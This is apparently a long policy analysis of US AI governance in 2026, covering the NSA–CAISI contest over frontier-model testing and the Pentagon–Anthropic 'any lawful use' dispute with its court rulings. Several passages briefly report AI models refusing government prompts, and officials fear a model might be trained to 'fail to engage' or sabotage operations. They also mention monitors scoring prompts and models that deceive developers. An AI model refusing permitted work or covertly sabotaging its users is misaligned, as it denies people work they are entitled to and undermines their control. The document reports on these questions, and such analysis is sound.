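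Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled at the last minute, saying that it might weaken America's lead in AI. According to The Next Web, the draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate and required developers of the most powerful systems to report to the government. If so, it is odd that the White House thought CAISI's announcement would conflict with the order. The draft may have changed several times while officials fought over it, or one of these accounts may be wrong. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model, three times as long as the final version.

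### What the June order gives each body

Trump signed the final order on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It assigns most of the work to the NSA, the Treasury and CISA, the civilian cyber agency. It does not mention CAISI, and a Commerce spokesperson declined to answer when Axios asked about the omission for *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*.

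| Task | Who does it | Commerce's part | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the defences of civilian agencies and widen access to AI security tools | CISA | None | 2 July |
| Set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | Treasury, consulting the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director | None | 2 July |
| Develop a classified benchmarking process | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted through NIST | 1 August |
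| Decide which models the scheme covers | Director of the NSA | None | No separate date |
| Design a voluntary scheme for early access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted through NIST | 1 August |

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models. These tests measure "advanced cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The NSA's director decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. The director does not have to consult Commerce, but under the Computer Security Act of 1987, the Commerce Secretary issued the standards with advice from the NSA.

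Keeping the tests secret has one technical advantage, which is that firms cannot train their models on the questions. But outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold is sensible, or whether officials apply it equally to every firm. The order allows the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". In a letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd (2026) took this to mean that the NSA's director would decide who sees the results. The wording is ambiguous. The sentence that gives the director the decision comes straight after the mention of sharing, but the decision seems to be about the threshold.

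The process also covers only models that are good at hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that deceives its developers, would not meet the definition without that ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift away from making AI systems behave as people intend and towards security against outside threats. CAISI could keep testing for other dangers under its own agreements, which the order did not cancel, but it received no new authority or money to do so.

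CISA must help agencies, states, rural hospitals and small banks get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But it was already short of staff and reportedly lacked access to Mythos. The order provides no new money for this work, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically asked for funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

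### A voluntary test

Firms can choose whether to submit their models for review. The order expressly rules out using its testing section to create a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models.

The 30-day window comes before a firm gives the model to "other trusted partners", such as banks and power plant operators, though press accounts often misdescribe it as the 30 days before public release. Suppose a firm plans to give a new model to a group of banks on 1 September and to the public on 1 November. The government could have the model from 2 August at the earliest, about three months before the public. Thirty days is a maximum, so a firm that offered the model for a week would still be taking part.

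The government can also help choose the trusted partners. Anthropic was already choosing its own and gave Mythos to another 150 organisations on the day Trump signed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

The president may not have had the power to create more than a voluntary scheme on his own. In *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (SecureWorld, 2026), Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck said existing national security laws offered "no obvious basis" for forcing firms to submit models. Congress could change that, for example by making testing a condition of government contracts. For now, a developer that dislikes the secret tests can decline them, and the Congressional Research Service warns that this could leave gaps in what the government knows.

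### How the government took Fable 5 off the market

Soon after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could stop a release by other means. In the second week of June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra safeguards. According to Gold, the Commerce Department then imposed export controls that forced the company to withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over concerns that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic objected that the decision was overblown and had no technical basis. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the government then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before allowing them back.

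Gold also reports that the White House pressed OpenAI to limit its strongest model to government-approved partners. OpenAI called this approach unsustainable. The government later worked closely with the company before GPT-5.6's public launch on 9 July.

These episodes put pressure on firms to take part in voluntary testing. A firm now knows that the government can take its next model off the market whether or not it submits the model for testing, and it may hope that early cooperation will make this less likely. The pressure came from export law, which the order's ban on mandatory clearance does not limit because the ban applies only to the order's own testing section.

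The ban on Fable 5 also makes it less clear that Commerce lost the fight over AI to the security agencies. CAISI is part of Commerce, and the government used Commerce's export powers to stop the release. But the department's leaders may not have made the decision, since other reports attribute the controls to the administration as a whole or to the White House. It is not publicly known whether tests by CAISI or the NSA prompted the controls. If the NSA's leaders did ask for the ban, it hurt their own agency, because parts of the NSA reportedly lost access to Mythos 5 as a result.

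### Testing without publication

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. Cairncross was among those who gave the instruction, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal described the June order as a victory for him and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

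The Journal expected CAISI to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies despite the pause. But Gold's sources said the White House had also barred CAISI from meetings with other agencies. That ban may have been temporary, because Gold also reports that CAISI was working with the NSA.

CAISI's published reports had been one of its main benefits to people outside government. It released an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, four days before the announcement that later disappeared. In his letter of 26 June, Budd argued that such reports help developers and businesses avoid Chinese models with serious security flaws. He praised the NSA's expertise and supported the administration's efforts to secure computer systems, but asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and publish as much as possible.

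The risk of misuse is a sound reason to withhold some results, but it does not explain a pause on every public report, including those on models that foreign firms had already released. A detailed account of how a model breaks into a power company's network would help anyone who wanted to repeat the attack, but CAISI could have kept such details secret and published overall scores. It still had not resumed publication by November, according to an Associated Press report, so it is hard to see the pause as a brief measure while the order took effect.

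The early-access scheme, due by 1 August, was also slow to become public. On 4 August the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other firms but would not release the text, and Forlini could not establish whether it was final. Later in the summer, people at the AI companies told CNN they were still unsure which models the scheme covered.

### The case for the NSA

The NSA knows a great deal about dangerous hacking tools because it studies foreign governments' attacks and carries out its own operations. It can compare a model's work with techniques that no civilian has seen and test the model against realistic copies of secret networks. CAISI would need clearances and a great deal of help from the NSA to do the same.

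The NSA also wants to test frontier models. At the end of August, its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta. A later summary in Defense One (2026) says he asked for "a wide range" of them. The June order guarantees neither, since a firm can refuse to submit any models. Kosiba also said the NSA was dealing extensively with frontier AI companies, but without a list of participating firms, outsiders can't tell how close the agency is to getting the access it wants.

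Kosiba's remarks also point to a conflict of interest. The NSA is both a tester of the models and a customer for them, and part of its job is to break into foreign computers. When a model finds a flaw in widely used software, a company should repair it, but the NSA might exploit it. The agency's defensive and offensive missions clashed in the same way over encryption standards. The Treasury's clearinghouse, which is supposed to get flaws repaired, might counter this problem if it learns of every flaw the models find.

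### The case for Commerce

CAISI's strongest argument is that its staff already do this work. Some officials told CNN that it was the only agency with the right staff and that the NSA's classification rules would make testing harder. A firm's engineers may need security clearances before the NSA can explain why their model crossed the threshold, while CAISI can discuss an unclassified test with anyone.

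But CAISI is very small. According to Gold, it had roughly 30 staff and a budget of less than $15 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at $10 million. Britain's equivalent has about three times the staff. CAISI has also had no permanent director since Fall resigned, and the head of NIST now runs both. In SecureWorld's article, Rajeev Gupta, co-founder of the insurance company Cowbell, questioned which agency had enough experts to keep up. He suggested an independent body funded and partly staffed by the firms, like the one the American nuclear industry created after the Three Mile Island accident.

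Commerce also claimed to have the firms' trust. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI shortly before the publication pause became known, and much of the industry told CNN that CAISI should be its main contact in government. The prediction that firms would shun intelligence agencies seems less well supported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publicly welcomed the June order, and Anthropic was already supplying the NSA. But these firms had good reason to be polite to an administration that could ban their products. The reactions of smaller and foreign developers would be better evidence, because they have less to gain from pleasing the US government.

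Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued that only the government can adequately measure some risks, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. He meant this as a reason to use CAISI more, but it could equally support using the NSA, which has the classified information needed to check what a model knows.

The two cases concern different work, so they do not really conflict. The NSA is the better judge of whether a model could break into a defended network, while CAISI is better placed to test for dangers unrelated to hacking and to publish results that companies and researchers can check. Budd's proposal to use both makes sense, but it would need a larger CAISI and an administration willing to let it publish.

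### The September accord

In September Trump turned from government testing to what he called self-policing by the firms. On 29 September executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with him at the White House. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each firm promised to work with outside auditors and set up a team to monitor what its models can do. An independent committee would supervise the team, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

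The accord appears to have no legal force, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. The accord also gives the government's own testers no obvious role. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, asked in the Associated Press report what government testing is for if the firms evaluate themselves and hire their own evaluators. The firms can also limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them, which would be harder with a regulator.

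On the same day, Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The other members he named were Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of the four comes from Commerce. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces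 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. ANI's *Trump forms Super Intelligence Force to cement US dominance in next-gen AI* describes a leadership of four, so the accounts may differ because Vance and Bessent belong to a larger group.

Trump tasked the Force with coordinating federal policy and the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* points out that his announcement set no timetable and did not specify what the Force could order anyone to do. Clayton said the group would review existing law and consider what Congress might add. He compared its task to financial regulation, where the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission developed risk models with the industry.

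Amos Toh of the Brennan Center saw the appointments of Clayton and Michael as a sign that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter for the executive branch to settle in secret. Two of the four leaders come from intelligence and defence. But Ferguson's agency protects consumers, and Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had his confirmation hearing for the intelligence job only in July. His selection therefore looks more like a president giving AI policy to an official he trusts than the intelligence agencies taking it over.

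The Justice Department set up its own task force in October to coordinate investigations and lawsuits involving AI. It also serves as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

### The December milestones

On 3 December members of the Force met the six firms and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. By 31 December 2026 each firm is supposed to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models, and to have announced how it will check that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the firms "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. These details come from a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials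 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The dates make it easier to notice if a firm does nothing. A firm could still meet all of them with weak standards and a compliant auditor, since it chooses the auditor and its own board reviews the result. The White House has not said what would happen to a firm that missed a deadline. The meeting suggests that the Force has taken charge of following up on the accord, even though Trump's announcement gave it no power to enforce one.

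### Agency independence or presidential control

Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the administration had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring CAISSI more attention and money. Zegart's history of the National Security Council partly supports the second view, because a weak office can become powerful if presidents find it useful. By the time of the report, CAISSI had not received a larger budget or a permanent director.

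Commerce clearly lost influence over testing. But the NSA does not answer to Commerce, so its gains at Commerce's expense are weak evidence that it is independent of its own superiors. Almost every known decision in the dispute came from the White House or had its support. The White House had the announcement deleted, stopped the reports and wrote the order that gives the NSA's director power over the threshold. Trump can change that order at any time. In Carpenter's terms, the NSA gained a task, and there is no sign that Trump assigned it reluctantly.

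There is slightly better evidence that the NSA gained independence from the Pentagon, its parent department. In May officials were completing a classified contract that would let the agency keep using Anthropic's products despite the Pentagon's ban on the firm. The contract left out the Pentagon's demand that the military be free to put the models to "any lawful use", and barred using the model on Americans' data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But the White House wanted the contract to be a template for other companies. The NSA seems to have got terms that differed from the Pentagon's because the White House approved of them.

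The NSA's position could strengthen over time. It has the secret tests and will learn from every model that firms submit, while few people outside the agency will be able to challenge its conclusions. The delegation model predicts that the White House will then leave more decisions to the NSA, unless it has competent testers of its own. CAISI's staff could fill that role, though about 30 people would find it hard, especially without a permanent director. If they managed it, an informal line to the White House might strengthen the president's control over the NSA while leaving Congress and the public knowing less about the models.

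The president has most of the legal authority, and Commerce's export powers gave the government a way to withdraw a model even though it could not compel the firm to submit it for testing. The firms still decide who gets early access, and they know their models best. The NSA has the classified knowledge and much of the cyber expertise, although it has relied on Anthropic's engineers to help it use Mythos. CAISI has experienced testers but little money. It would be better evidence of the NSA's independence if its director put a model above or below the threshold against the White House's wishes and the president let the decision stand. Because the process is classified, such a decision might not become public for years.

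## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

The contract that officials were completing for the NSA in May 2026 left out the words "any lawful use". The Pentagon had spent the previous winter trying to make Anthropic accept those words, and banned the firm's products when Anthropic refused.

Both sides gave emails, memoranda and sworn statements to the courts, so outsiders can follow this dispute more closely than most. The fullest account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side contested. Several of these facts rest on statements by Anthropic's executives, which the government did not rebut but which are not independent proof.

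### What the Pentagon bought

American defence and intelligence agencies started using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a family of models made for national security customers, through other contractors' platforms. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and an award worth up to $200 million followed in July 2025. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes Anthropic as the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks.

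The commercial version of Claude has three kinds of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov had weaker safeguards. A monitor scored each prompt for risk, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The usage policy was also looser, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means weapons that attack people without a human decision.

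Lin found that these limits were purely contractual. Once Claude Gov was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. To change anything, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud companies would test before the Pentagon installed it. If an officer had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have found out only if somebody told the firm or the press. A cloud company has more power over its customers because it runs the machines. In 2025, for example, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit.

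The government seems to have been content with this arrangement at first. Outside the talks over its terms, Anthropic heard only praise for Claude's performance, and the Pentagon recorded no supply chain concern about the firm before March 2026. The one known complaint came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some prompts in 2025. The agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

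### From negotiation to ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general-purpose AI portal. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, exchanged draft contract language by email from December until early March.

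Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI allowed things that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

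Two episodes made the Pentagon more suspicious. In one, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the firm in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but a commander could reasonably take this to mean needing a company's permission during a battle. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

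In the other episode, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation while talking to a software company that supported the Pentagon. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The documents in the California case do not show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

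On 9 January the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. After that, Michael would have needed an exception to Hegseth's policy to give Anthropic what it wanted.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the firm's concerns "understandable". But he said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and that suppliers would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic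 to supply Claude without the limits.

The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude is too risky to use, while invoking the Defense Production Act would imply that it is essential. They make more sense as bargaining tactics, since both would make it harder for Anthropic to refuse. The Pentagon did not invoke the Act, so it is uncertain what compulsion could have achieved. The government could perhaps have removed the two limits from the contract, but it would still have needed Anthropic's researchers to train a version of Claude that was good at the forbidden work.

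Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department made military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this ban would have stopped a company that makes army boots from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

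### Designation under two laws

On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems. Congress wrote it because it feared attacks on military systems through the global trade in information technology. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies across government procurement. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that another law sends challenges under the 2018 Act straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts.

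Section 3252 lets the Secretary skip the usual procedure for barring a contractor, but Congress and the Pentagon had put other checks in its place. The department's own rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk first. That official, who might have restrained the Pentagon's leaders, did not do so and seems to have had no part in the decision. Instead, the California record contains a four-page memo by Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic. It is dated one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael said that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for AI risks. The Secretary must also tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters to the committees did not discuss any.

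Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He said the risk had grown when the firm insisted on its terms and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, the day after the designations, he sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which would have made the deadline 1 September. Guidance for contractors published by Mondaq gives a later deadline, 30 September, for ending all Anthropic-related activities. The department also asked contractors to certify that they were not using the firm's products.

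### The California ruling

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin blocked the measures before her while the case continued. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, without deciding whether it was lawful. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

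In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The same two limits had been in force for two years, during which the government had cleared the firm for classified work. Officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute became public, and Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's politics and attitude in their announcements.

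The government replied that it would have seen the same danger if Anthropic had refused quietly. But Lin pointed out that government lawyers also said they feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract allowed. If so, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the danger, and Anthropic's refusal alone does not explain the ban.

Lin also found that § 3252 did not cover Anthropic's conduct. The law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read this as aimed at hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government had dropped its claim that the firm could interfere with a deployed model, and had no evidence that the Pentagon's own tests would miss a flaw in a new model. She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting.

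Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump's order breached the separation of powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude through its normal procedures.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under § 4713 by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. He reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. According to RedState, he wrote that the court had no reason to doubt the firm's "noble intentions".

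Katsas thought the Pentagon had good grounds for concern. Claude had refused some government requests, and the argument over the overseas operation had left officials unsure what it would do. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his conclusion that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". A defence system that relied on Claude might therefore "fail to engage".

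This seems to contradict Lin's finding that Anthropic could not enforce its limits, but the judges were mostly concerned with different models. Anthropic could not change the copy already on the Pentagon's machines, but it could train refusals into the next model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority considered this sufficient even though the government had abandoned its claim about deployed models. Lin had also considered future models, but she relied on the Pentagon's power to test them and decide when to install them.

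The Pentagon's fear of sabotage has some basis, because no test can cover every request a soldier might make. But any supplier could hide a flaw in a model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other opaque AI systems. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in saying openly which work it objected to, and a firm planning sabotage would have had more reason to keep its objections quiet.

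| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Trump's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February, and the § 3252 designation | The § 4713 designation |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct the law covers | Covert sabotage or subversion | Also openly training a model to refuse tasks |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
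| Failure to give advance notice | Breach of due process | Harmless, since earlier notice would not have changed Hegseth's decision; no breach of due process, since the Pentagon promptly gave its reasons and let Anthropic contest them |
| Result | Permanent ban on enforcing the measures | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its systems and contract work |

Both rulings can stand because they concern separate government actions under laws with different wording. In practice, the Pentagon can bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but not elsewhere in their business. Even for Pentagon work, contractors do not have to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq.

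The two courts' views on motive are harder to reconcile. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day in the same dispute, so it would be strange if he signed one to punish criticism and the other for unrelated reasons. Lin was also reviewing the angry announcements of 27 February, which may partly explain the difference. She gave great weight to the timing and to Michael's friendly email, while the D.C. Circuit was more willing to trust the Secretary's judgement about national security.

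### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

At the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. In her dissent, she argued that Congress meant the 2018 Act to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not to cover an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

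Her warning applies well beyond AI, because every software company decides what its product will and will not do, and the majority's definition of manipulation could therefore cover nearly all of them. The Secretary must still show a significant risk and explain why milder measures would fail, but the majority accepted Hegseth's thin explanation on the second point.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers almost every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that supporters of the request included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians. The government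 opposed the request on 18 November.

The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and full courts of appeals rarely rehear cases. The government had appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports no further action in the California case after the permanent injunction.

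### What rival firms accepted

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in an internal memo that later reached the press, though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract. A software limit could in principle restrict the Pentagon more effectively than a clause the supplier cannot monitor, but outsiders would need to see how it worked to judge whether it did.

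According to Senator Warren, all eight firms on the Pentagon's classified networks accepted its general principle. OpenAI says it still rejected the clause on minimal refusal rates, so a firm can apparently accept the principle and negotiate the details. Without the full contracts, it is impossible to tell how much Anthropic's rivals conceded.

Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Trade associations also backed Anthropic and told the California court that their members feared similar treatment.

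### Whether other agencies kept using Claude

Most of the agencies named in the California case moved quickly to obey Trump's order. The Treasury and the State Department cut ties with Anthropic, the government's personnel office blocked Claude, and the agency that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories told the company to stop work. Lin found no evidence that a few agencies, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve's board, had taken part.

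Lin's order of 26 March allowed agencies to return to Anthropic, and the firm's new Mythos model soon gave them a reason to. According to press reports cited in Lin's August ruling, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model. The NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it, although NASA had ended at least some of its access to Claude only weeks earlier. On 17 April Amodei discussed cooperation on Mythos with senior White House officials.

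These agencies were probably not defying the president, since a court had blocked his order and his staff were talking to the firm. The Pentagon, however, kept its ban under § 4713 and continued moving its classified work to other suppliers.

### Who should set the limits

The case for the Pentagon starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss Amodei. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) was the only outside group to support the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its lawyer Joel Thayer argued that a company may decline the government's business, but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Commanders also need to know before an operation whether their equipment will work. If every supplier wrote its own rules, commanders would have to check many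 contracts, some with vague terms that the supplier and the military might read differently.

Anthropic's case depends on the difference between commanding the military and selling to it. The firm claimed a right to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, not to stop the Pentagon from using such weapons. This is much weaker than a veto when many other suppliers are available, as Hegseth said they were. The Pentagon's argument would be stronger if Claude were the only model that could do a vital job, or if the department could not replace it in time.

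The weakness of "any lawful use" as a limit on surveillance is that government lawyers usually decide first whether a secret programme is lawful, and outsiders can seldom challenge their decision. A supplier's objection can therefore be useful, particularly where technology has changed faster than the law. But Anthropic's usage policy was a poor substitute for a law, because the firm could not see whether the Pentagon was complying and had already given up most of its other restrictions in negotiations.

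The disagreement over weapons is easier to resolve than the one over surveillance, at least in principle. Amodei objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough, which better models and convincing tests could address. But better models would make the surveillance problem worse, because the government could do more with the data it collected.

### What leverage each side had

The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic and punish it as a warning to other suppliers. Without the designations, Anthropic's refusal would have risked an award worth up to $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, at least twenty times as much. That estimate assumed the wider measures would take effect, but Lin stopped them. The surviving ban on Pentagon work should cost the firm less, and the government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue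 was growing. The ban still gives other suppliers, especially smaller firms that depend on military customers, a reason to think carefully before refusing a clause.

The pressure did not get the Pentagon the contract it wanted, and Anthropic kept both limits. The company's strongest leverage was Mythos, a model that only it could supply and that agencies wanted a month after the ban. That leverage will last only while Anthropic's models are hard to replace. The government also had other ways to hurt the company, as it showed in June when export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models.

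The Pentagon had legal authority, though the courts removed part of it. It also controlled the copies of Claude on its own machines and knew how it used them. Anthropic knew its models' weaknesses, employed the people who could retrain them, and decided what to offer next. Neither side could use money to control the other, because the Pentagon could pay another supplier and Anthropic had plenty of other customers. The Pentagon could stop using Claude, but it could not make Anthropic accept "any lawful use".

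## Project Maven and the Pentagon's reliance on Palantir

The Pentagon used Claude on classified networks mainly through products made by the data analysis company Palantir, especially its Maven Smart System. To stop using Anthropic's model, the Pentagon therefore had to replace Claude inside Palantir's platform. Project Maven began in 2017 and has since passed between several Pentagon offices, with Palantir as its main contractor for most of that time.

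### Google leaves and Palantir arrives

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, because its drones were recording far more than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, directed the small team, which worked under the department's intelligence chief. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, illustrates the problem with a satellite company's estimate that one analyst would have needed 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

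Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its work on military AI. Palantir took over soon afterwards. The project survived the loss of its best-known supplier, probably because it was still small and few people depended on it. Google has since returned to military work.

### From the intelligence office to the research chief

Around 2022 the Biden administration split Maven between two parts of the Pentagon. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses maps and satellite images, took the imagery work, including the AI models that recognise vehicles and buildings. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) paid for Palantir's licences and managed the text-processing functions.

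The NGA gained more from this split. It had the image data and the specialists, and in 2023 its part of Maven became a permanent programme with its own budget. It also decided whether the Smart System and its underlying cloud computing were secure enough to run on military networks. CDAO controlled the payments to Palantir but needed the NGA's approval to run the system.

CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary until 2025, when the department placed it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael took over the office's budget and its contracts with AI firms. The NGA kept its share of Maven for the time being.

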